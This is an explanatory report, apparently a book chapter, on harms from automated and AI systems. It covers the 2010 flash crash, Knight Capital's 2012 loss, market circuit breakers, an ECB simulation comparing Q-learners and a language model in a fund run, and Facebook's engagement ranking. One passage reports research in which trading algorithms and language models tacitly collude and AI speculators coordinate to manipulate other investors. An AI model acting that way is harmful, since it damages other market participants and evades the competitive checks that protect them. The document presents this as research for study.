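- By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought many of them at first. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.
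- Just before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remained, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.
- At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.
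- Many individual shares kept falling. Investors had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level, and few buyers were left to meet them.
- By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price.

At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 per cent. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020), by SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade body, puts the temporary loss in share value at around $1 trillion. Most shares recovered most or all of their losses by the close.

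Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. Market makers who had to quote a price but did not want to trade would offer to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000, and once the real orders had gone, these were the only offers left. Almost two-thirds of the shares in the cancelled trades had sold for less than a dollar, according to *the 2010 flash crash* (2018), on the blog Trust Street.

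The exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from the last price at 2:40. The SEC's chair said that month that the cancellations covered 286 securities. If a share's last price at 2:40 was $100, a sale at $40 was cancelled, but someone who had sold at $41 had to accept the loss.

The pause worked by giving buyers time to return. It lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program and was evidently enough. The CME's system triggered it when a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the price by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent. During the pause people could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

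### Why the price fell so far

The fund company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. This was partly reasonable, because a busy market can usually absorb a bigger sale, but trading volume doesn't show whether buyers want to keep what they bought.

Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, and the program then sells 900. Fast traders buy them but don't want to hold them, so they pass them among themselves, and every pass counts as a trade. If this raises the market's volume to 40,000, the program sells 3,600 contracts in the next minute, although no new buyer has appeared. The fast traders now have more to get rid of, so they trade even faster, and the program speeds up again.

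The real figures fit this pattern. Over the previous three days the E-mini had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute. At that volume the program would have sold around 530 a minute and needed well over two hours to finish. On 6 May it sold an average of about 2,600 a minute up to the pause. Other nervous investors were also trading heavily, so the feedback explains only part of the difference. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle judged that this "hot potato" trading sped up the sale and probably increased its effect on the price. A fixed ceiling of 500 contracts a minute would have limited the program's sales to about 6,700 by the pause, instead of 35,000.

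High-frequency traders were obvious suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, with account numbers, for 6 May and the three days before. Among more than 15,000 accounts they looked for those that traded constantly but held little. They classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the others as Market Makers, and estimated how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second:

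Δ*y*ₜ = α + φΔ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢ(Δ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ ÷ 0.25) + εₜ, summed over *i* = 0 to 20

Here *y* is the group's holdings, *p* is the price, 0.25 is the smallest price step and ε is the unexplained remainder. Each βᵢ measures how many contracts the group adds now for a one-step price rise *i* seconds ago. In normal trading δ was negative for both groups, because both kept bringing their holdings back towards zero. But β₀ was positive for the High Frequency Traders, who bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and negative for the Market Makers, who bought as it fell.

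If the High Frequency Traders had panicked on 6 May, the coefficients describing their trading should have changed. While the price was falling, only one coefficient differed significantly from its usual value, and a joint test found no significant change. The Market Makers' behaviour did change. The High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the two groups together held fewer than 6,000, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

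The fast traders' normal behaviour could still do harm in an abnormal market. On the three days before the crash, they did 34 per cent of the selling that used up waiting buy orders, but 55 per cent of it in the last 100 contracts before each price drop. That matters little when plenty of buy orders are waiting, but much more when there are only 1,050. In Kyle's summary, they softened the fall while buying and worsened it while selling, but were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

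The paper is also not independent support for the official account, because all four authors had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors and the regulators based part of their report on an early version of the analysis.

Others doubted that one sale could explain so much. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company never placed orders that would trade at once, which would make it harder to see how it pushed the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half the orders in the sale were market orders, which do trade at once at the best price available. They suspected instead that the arbitrage that normally keeps the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had broken down.

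CME Group, the exchange's owner, defended its market in *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), published four days after the crash. The paper used trading volume as one indicator of liquidity. At its peak, volume was nearly eight times as high in E-minis as in the matching fund, but that peak came just as the buy orders were running out. The selling program's design also assumed that heavy trading means plenty of buyers.

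Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the conditions behind it. Sarao placed large numbers of orders that he meant to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, misleads other traders about how much demand there is to buy or sell, so they adjust their prices. He later admitted adding to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including 6 May, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

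How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. The CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016) lists at least 12 days on which he successfully manipulated the E-mini, and tens of thousands of attempts over five years. Only one of those days ended in a crash like this, so his orders may have weakened an already thin market but cannot have been enough to cause the crash.

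Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit", and the evidence supports him. The crash also involved more than one kind of failure. The fund company's selling program was badly designed, the fast traders' software apparently worked as built, and Sarao's spoofing was misuse. Testing each program separately would probably have revealed a fault only in the selling program.

### Knight Capital

Knight's failure was simpler than the May 2010 crash. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

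Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS had an old feature, Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and never tested Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even after the customer's order was complete if anyone switched it back on.

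In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

The scheme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders continuously, and SMARS stayed connected to the market while Knight's technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, so the switch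 now activated Power Peg on those as well.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold another $3.15 billion short, so it owed shares it didn't have. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of the error.

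Basic checks would have prevented or limited this. The SEC found that a second look at the servers could have averted it. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that size. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

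In October 2011, the year before Knight's larger loss, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could also send bad orders.

In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

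A more capable program would not have helped if Knight had installed it in the same way. The US rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders was already in force. The SEC had adopted it in November 2010, Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they complied, and the chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

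### Price bands, halts and order limits

Soon after the 2010 crash, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, proposed a trial of trading pauses for shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it would stop for five minutes. Such a pause limits the damage, but only after a bad trade has happened.

Price bands, which American exchanges introduced in 2013, block trades too far from a share's recent average price. For most large companies, the limit is normally 5 per cent above or below the average over the last five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The one-cent trades of 2010 would now be impossible in such shares. A share can still fall a long way if it falls more slowly, because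 the band moves down with the average.

Halts also apply to the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. It gave investors time to think, but they had good reason to sell and prices fell further.

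Alongside these market-wide rules, the rule that Knight broke requires each broker to set limits on its orders and stop any that are too large, mispriced or apparently duplicated before they reach an exchange. Regulators also introduced formal rules for testing exchanges' systems, replacing the exchanges' voluntary principles, though SIFMA maintains that the exchanges were already doing most of this.

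The safeguards sometimes cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, so they stayed away, and some funds sold for far less than the value of their holdings.

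A trading error at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 was a better test of order limits. A London trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but typed the figure into the field for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in small pieces over the day. A single pop-up window had given the trader 711 warnings, but it showed only the first 18 lines and let the trader dismiss them all without reading the rest. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order about 15 minutes later.

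By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. Sweden's main share index fell by about 8 per cent at one point before recovering most of the loss. Citigroup lost about $48 million, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million in 2024.

The automatic block removed more than half of the order, and because the program worked slowly, less than 1 per cent of the remainder reached the market. But a trader had no plausible reason to sell $189 billion of shares in a day. A fixed limit of even $1 billion would have rejected the whole order. Citigroup relied instead on a warning that a busy person could dismiss. It still had a gap in the same kind of control ten years after Knight's loss.

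### Why the losses stayed bounded

The $1 trillion loss on 6 May 2010 was a fall in share prices. The companies had the same factories and customers at 3 p.m. as at 2:30, so investors had good reason to buy once they realised how far prices had fallen. Unlike a collision or an infection, a trade can also be undone, and the exchanges could cancel the worst ones.

Much of Knight's $460 million loss was a transfer to the traders on the other side, who gained when Knight sold shares too cheaply or paid too much for them. The loss was a disaster for Knight's shareholders, but society lost much less, so the $460 million figure overstates the social harm when trading failures are compared with other AI harms.

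People could also stop the programs. Knight's software was out of control in that its owners did not understand it, but it did nothing to keep itself running. The CME's pause stopped all E-mini trading at once, whatever software the traders used.

Luck also helped, because the 2010 crash happened more than an hour before the stock market closed. A fund that has borrowed $90 to hold $100 of shares has only $1 of its own money left after a 9 per cent fall. The lender may do nothing if the price recovers within half an hour, but if the market closes at the low, the lender is likely to demand cash. The fund would then have to sell shares the next morning into a falling market, which may push other indebted funds into the same position.

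Automated selling contributed to a larger crash in 1987 without causing a lasting crisis. On 19 October the Dow fell by almost 23 per cent. One cause was "portfolio insurance", a strategy in which large investors sold futures on computer signals whenever prices fell, so that each round of sales triggered another. The Federal Reserve promised to keep banks supplied with cash, and the American economy kept growing. In 2008, by contrast, heavily indebted banks had made real losses on mortgages, which a pause in trading could not recover.

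A trading failure could therefore start a lasting crisis if it bankrupted a firm that many others relied on, or if it struck when banks and funds were already short of money. That makes automated trading closer to a risk factor, in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's sense, than to a likely cause of catastrophe by itself. Severe recessions do enormous harm, but countries have recovered from them before.

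*The Flash Crash: An Examination of Shareholder Wealth and Market Quality* reports that after the 2010 crash the gap between buying and selling prices widened and there were fewer orders at the best prices, especially for shares with cancelled trades. Europe's debt crisis was getting worse in the same weeks, so it is hard to tell how much of this longer-term damage came from the crash.

Sudden falls and recoveries have continued. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a similar event in the US government debt market in October 2014, and suggest that such events may be part of the "new normal". Every case so far has been brief, which is some evidence that the next will be too, but weaker evidence if the trading programs change. Different firms' programs have usually differed enough that some bought when others sold, but central banks have warned that AI agents built on the same few models might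 all sell together.

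## One financial decision given to a narrow learner and to a language model

Unlike the main programs in the 2010 crash and Knight's loss, many newer trading systems learn from experience, and some investors now ask language models what to do with their money. These two kinds of system rarely do the same job, so it is hard to say which is more dangerous. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper the European Central Bank published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared them by having both decide whether to withdraw money from an investment fund.

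### A run on a fund

A mutual fund pools investors' money and lets them redeem, or cash in, their shares at the current price. If many redeem at once, the fund has to sell assets quickly at a discount, and the investors who stay bear the cost. An investor who expects others to leave therefore has a reason to leave too, as in a bank run.

The simulated fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never leave, and the other 30 choose at the same time. Redeeming pays 1. To raise that 1 in cash, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays receives:

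(50 − 1.25*W*) ÷ (50 − *W*) × 2θ

The fraction is the amount left in the fund for each investor who stayed, and 2θ is the return on that amount. The variable θ measures how sound the fund's investments are, from 0 to 1. The payoffs from staying, for three values of θ, are as follows.

| θ | Nobody else redeems | 20 others redeem | All 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
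| 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.05 |

An investor should redeem at 0.45 and stay at 0.80, whatever the others do. At 0.60, staying is better only if fewer than 20 others leave, so everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, and theory does not determine which will happen. There are two stable outcomes throughout the range from 0.5 to about 0.77. Any redemption above 0.5 is wasteful, because all the investors would do better if they all stayed.

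### The two kinds of investor

The narrow system used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimate of what each action pays in each situation. Here it had 75 situations and two actions, so everything it learned fitted into 150 numbers. It did not have the payoff formula. After each round it saw what its action had paid and adjusted one number:

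new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest reward counts. Anand and colleagues used 0.1. A Q-learner usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes it explores by choosing at random. The chance of exploring was 100 per cent in the first round and shrank slightly every round, to under 1 per cent by the end. Thirty learners played 500,000 rounds together, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times.

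For the general system, the researchers used DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each of the 30 investors was a separate request to the model. Apart from the private signals in one version of the game, all 30 requests had the same wording, which included the payoff formula and the numbers. The researchers set the model's randomness to its minimum. The model made one decision per request, without practice, and they ran the exercise three times. They used another language model to sort R1's reasoning by the predictions it contained about the other investors.

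### Where they agreed and where they split

Both systems did what theory predicts in the easy cases. All 30 investors redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and all stayed when θ was above the middle range.

Within the middle range, the Q-learners still moved together. In repeated simulations, they all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. Staying becomes worthwhile at that point for someone who assumes that each of the others will decide by tossing a coin. The Q-learners wasted some money by redeeming between 0.5 and 0.56, but an observer could have predicted exactly when they would redeem.

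At a θ of 0.55, the language model's 30 copies split. Some stayed after producing reasoning that everyone would stay because that was best for all. Others redeemed after producing reasoning that predicted a rush to safety, gave the two choices equal odds or considered only the worst case. None of this reasoning was bad, but the prompt gave no hint about what the others would do, so tiny numerical differences between requests were enough to change how the model reasoned. The result was a partial run whose size would be hard to forecast.

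Fewer copies redeemed when the researchers removed every mention of funds and money from the prompt and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B". They suspect that training with human feedback makes language models cautious about money, but they did not test this. If they are right, a company could make its customers more or less likely to join a run by rewriting a few lines of text.

### The hot stove effect

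The largest difference appeared when the researchers added the risk of default. The fund now earned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain return of 2θ. The average return is the same, so an investor who cares only about the average should behave as before.

The language model did, and its reasoning even contained the right break-even points. At a θ of 0.55, for example, staying stops being worthwhile once 13.3 other investors leave, and the copies' average answer was 13.6.

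The Q-learners mostly kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.85, even though staying at that level gave them an 85 per cent chance of doubling their money if the others stayed too, and was the better choice on average even if all the others left. Anand and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

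An invented example with one learner shows how it works. Suppose staying pays 1.2 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1.08, while redeeming always pays 1. The learner's estimate for staying is correct, at 1.08, and *a* is 0.5. Then the fund defaults:

1.08 + 0.5 × (0 − 1.08) = 0.54

Redeeming now has the higher estimate, so the learner redeems. It updates only the estimate for the action it took, so its estimate for staying remains 0.54. Two good rounds of staying would raise that estimate to 0.87 and then to 1.035, enough to make the learner stay again. But a learner that no longer explores never gets those rounds, so it keeps redeeming.

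A lower learning rate delays this but does not prevent it. If *a* is 0.1 and the estimate has climbed to 1.2, one default cuts it only to 1.08, and the learner stays. A second default within the next three rounds takes the estimate below 1, and over thousands of rounds, two defaults that close together are almost certain to happen.

The full simulations behaved similarly. At a θ of 0.8, the Q-learners first learned to stay, which was correct, but most later drifted back to redeeming. The fastest learners switched back first, and the slowest were still staying when the simulation ended. When losses were smaller, with a default still paying 0.75 and the average return unchanged, the learners stopped redeeming at a θ about 0.2 lower.

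This is a design failure with a fairly clear remedy. A learner that kept exploring would continue to sample the good outcomes and correct its estimate. The paper objects that exploration costs money, so firms are likely to cut it back. That is plausible, but it means the failure depends on how much firms spend on exploration.

The comparison also favours the language model because its prompt stated the probability of default, while the Q-learners had to learn it by losing money. A few lines of code with the same formula could have calculated the average return and ignored the default risk just as well. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the odds more clearly than it shows any advantage of general systems over narrow ones.

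### Private signals

Real investors don't know exactly how sound a fund is. In another version of the game, each investor received a private reading of θ that was off by up to 0.01 or up to 0.05. In theory, this makes a run easier to predict, because each investor knows that the others have similar readings and can use that to guess what they will do. Only one stable outcome remains, in which each investor redeems if their reading is below a cut-off. With these settings, the cut-off is about 0.57.

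The language model's behaviour became much more orderly. At a θ of 0.55 and with the larger errors, all 30 copies reasoned that the others would follow a cut-off. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, but this time the split arose from differences in their readings.

Small errors in the Q-learners' readings changed little, and their behavior stayed close to the theory. Larger errors made them redeem too often, because those with bad readings left, which reduced what the others earned by staying. But because their information differed slightly, some redeemed and others stayed round after round, so there was no longer a complete run.

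The researchers also varied the cost of selling the fund's assets quickly. Wasteful redemptions by the language model rose with that cost, as theory predicts. Q-learners that faced default risk and had accurate readings redeemed at almost every θ, whatever the cost.

### From 30 simulated investors to a market

In a simulation, researchers can rerun the same crisis and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a real market. *Ex Machina* is therefore good evidence that the hot stove effect can cause a run without any bad news, though it gives no evidence of how often this would happen.

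The game leaves out much of what stops real runs. No outside investor can buy the fund's assets when they become cheap, and no manager can suspend redemptions or overrule a program. A real firm would probably not let a system with 150 numbers make such a decision alone. Each simulated population contained only Q-learners or only copies of one language model, whereas a real fund's investors would include both, along with many people. The language model also never suffered a loss. An agent that remembered earlier defaults might show some version of the hot stove effect too, and Anand and colleagues suggest letting language models learn from repeated play as a next step.

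Their first recommendation is that regulators collect data on the types of AI that investors use and how firms train them. Without such data, nobody can tell which of the simulated populations a real market resembles.

### Herding and shared models

Investors in a market, unlike those in the fund game, can often see one another's choices, and they may herd, copying other people's trades instead of relying on their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and made more rational decisions than the human participants had. Wider use of AI advice might therefore lead to fewer bubbles.

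The models did herd when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit, because copying others is sometimes the best choice. Suppose a share is equally likely to be good or bad, and each investor has a private clue that is right two times in three. Two people have already bought, each because of a good clue, and the price has not moved. A third investor with a bad clue should still buy, since two good clues and one bad one make the odds 2 to 1 that the share is good. But the third purchase gives the fourth investor no new information, and everyone may follow the first two into a bad share. Hansen and Lee also found some human biases in the models, so the models are not fully rational.

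Central banks worry more about another route to the same result, correlated failure, in which systems that share a model, data or a rule make the same mistake at the same moment. If 30 investors each redeem by mistake one time in ten, independently of one another, an average of three will redeem at once, and the chance that 20 or more will is less than one in a trillion. If all 30 follow a single model that makes the mistake one time in ten, the average is still three, but one time in ten they all redeem together and cause a run.

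In *Ex Machina*, thirty copies of one language model, given identical instructions, disagreed whenever the right choice depended on what the others did. Thirty Q-learners, each with its own table, all failed in the same way because they had the same learning rule and had experienced the same defaults. A shared general model is therefore neither necessary for correlated failure nor always enough to cause it. But the copies all made the same choice when the prompt pointed clearly to one answer, and a false but convincing news report might have the same effect on thousands of agents.

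### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs could also harm a market through tacit collusion, in which competitors keep their profits high without communicating. Anand and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and co-authors in which price-setting Q-learners reliably learned to do this. They also cite later work that found the same with language models. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and their co-authors found tacit collusion among Q-learners that trade financial assets.

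Dou and his co-authors call one form of this "algorithmic stupidity", because the programs reach a profitable outcome without playing the strategy that game theory prescribes. A bias like the hot stove effect could produce it. If aggressive trading sometimes brings a large loss, every learner may give it up, and all of them then earn more because competition is weaker. A similar bias cost the learners money in the fund game, but in a trading market the losses could fall on everyone else, and the firms that owned the programs would have little reason to correct it.

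Systems that plan ahead might do more. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Dou and Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. For example, speculators might buy a share at $100 and push it to $103. The positive-feedback investors then push it to $108, and the speculators sell to them before the price falls. The speculators' first purchases make sense only as part of a plan, which works better if none of them sells too early.

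This possibility comes from research, and there is no known case of AI agents doing it in a real market. It would also be hard to classify as poor design or misalignment, because each program would be making money as its owner wanted. Engineering each program better would probably make the problem worse.

### The Bank of England's view in 2026

The Bank of England has been unusually open about these risks. Its Financial Policy Committee looks for systemic risks, meaning threats to the whole financial system. In a speech on AI and financial stability, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), external member Jonathan Hall warned that "deep trading agents" might collude or amplify shocks, and said that heads of trading would answer for the consequences, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk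 from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

The same parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed in April 2026 and said it was running simulations focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In one of them, Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Although still a simulation, it should come closer to real trading than the fund game does.

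In a June speech to other central bankers, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person could not realistically approve everything an agent does. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, warned that agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis. She raised the idea of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, similar to the circuit breakers exchanges already use. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* treated the speech as a possible change of policy, because the Bank had for years considered its existing rules sufficient.

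Her most immediate concern, however, was that new general-purpose models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) likewise named cyber attacks and operational failures as the risks that advanced AI had significantly increased. Banks may also have to install urgent software fixes more often, and rushed fixes can themselves cause failures. On the Bank's assessment, general systems already threaten finance, mainly because they could help someone break into a bank and much less because of how they invest.

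In November, Hall returned to the subject of trading, warning that autonomous agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control groups of agents, and to the growing number of firms that depend on the same technology and suppliers. The committee also accepted that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each one worked as intended, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

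The committee still judged that the most important parts of the financial system made only limited use of agents. A survey published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority supports this. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. According to Business Quarter, some 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent, or about two firms, had given any agent broad autonomy. The survey covers only firms that chose to take part, and Breeden expects that trading firms' use of agents could change quickly.

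## Recommendation systems: what ranking for engagement does to people

Few financial firms let AI agents act without a person's approval, but social media companies have let simpler software do so for more than a decade. This software, called a recommendation system, picks and orders the posts or videos each user sees. It is probably the narrow system that most people encounter most often, and it is the first link in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's chain from social media to a pandemic. Critics say these systems have made politics angrier, made teenagers depressed and contributed to mass killing in Myanmar. There is much better evidence about what the systems show people than about how it affects them.

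### How a feed gets its order

Platforms differ in the details, but most feeds work in roughly this way:

1. The system collects candidates, meaning posts the user might see. Some come from accounts the user follows, others from strangers whose posts appealed to similar users. In 2023 Twitter said it picked about 1,500 candidates at a time from some 500 million posts a day.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely the user is to like, share, comment on or finish watching each one.
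3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first.
4. It records what the user does, and those clicks become training data for the next predictions.

A post's score is therefore *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where each *p* is the chance of a particular reaction and each *w* is the weight given to that reaction. The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company choose the weights. Here are two invented posts scored under two sets of weights.

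| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if both count equally | Score if a comment counts 15 times a like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Post B | 5% | 4% | 0.09 | 0.65 |

Post A might be a photo of a friend's new baby, and post B a sneer at the other political party. B ranks above A when a comment counts for more than about 1.7 likes. The posts and the model's predictions are the same in both columns.

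In the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. A formula of this kind gives an angry reply the same weight as a friendly one, so a user who argues under a post about immigration may see more posts about immigration.

### Facebook's new weights in 2018

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour interaction with friends and family, because research suggested that passively watching videos was bad for people. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked company documents to show that Facebook also made the change because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

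The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Another account of the leaked documents, *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, gives 15 to 30 points for a text comment, depending on its length. The example uses the low end of that range, and at 30 points post B would lead by 1.25 to 0.40. In 2017, Facebook had already begun counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. CNN Business quoted a question from an internal note about how staff could use rigorous research to set such weights "in a little over one month". A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the measure was based on a good deal of research and that the company had tested several versions.

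The change partly worked by the company's measures. The fall in comments slowed, and more people used Facebook each day than would have otherwise. Posts from close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But staff found that publishers and political parties were changing what they wrote. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that a post mocking white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals drew little response. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain told the company that harsh attacks got the most engagement.

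These complaints came from people with an interest in the matter. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, and a party that has run a nasty campaign has an incentive to blame an algorithm for it. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new weights, so it does not show how much the clashes or the weights contributed. Facebook's spokesman pointed out that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

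The documents give better evidence of what the company knew. Its data scientists wrote that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They proposed removing a boost for posts predicted to spread through long chains of resharing. Early tests on health and civic posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those posts in spring 2020. When staff asked to extend it, Zuckerberg said he would not accept a material loss of engagement. Such changes may not always have reduced engagement. Facebook later cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, and according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, engagement did not change.

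The system's objective was poorly designed if the aim was users' well-being, and the company's own staff said so within a year or so. But the system followed its weights correctly, and the company kept them partly because they served the business. Better engineering would have helped only if managers had wanted a different result.

### Myanmar

The most serious charge against any recommendation system concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign against them. Soldiers killed thousands and burned hundreds of villages, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate and called for senior generals to be investigated for genocide. The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where most users thought of Facebook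 as the internet. It judged the company's response slow and ineffective.

In 2022 Amnesty International went further, arguing that Facebook's ranking had actively promoted the hatred as well as hosting it. That claim concerns one of several causes that are easy to confuse.

People wrote the posts, and their followers would have seen many of them in a chronological feed too. Nationalist monks such as Ashin Wirathu had large followings. The New York Times reported in 2018 that Myanmar's army had as many as 700 people working on a covert propaganda operation that used fake Facebook accounts and pages about pop stars.

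Facebook failed to take the posts down. According to Reuters, the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, although millions of people in Myanmar used Facebook. The company admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. More reviewers could have removed these posts regardless of the ranking formula.

Myanmar's army killed Rohingya in 2017 under orders. It had also driven more than 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, before Facebook existed. Mass expulsion therefore did not require engagement ranking, though ranking could still have made the 2017 violence worse or increased public support for it.

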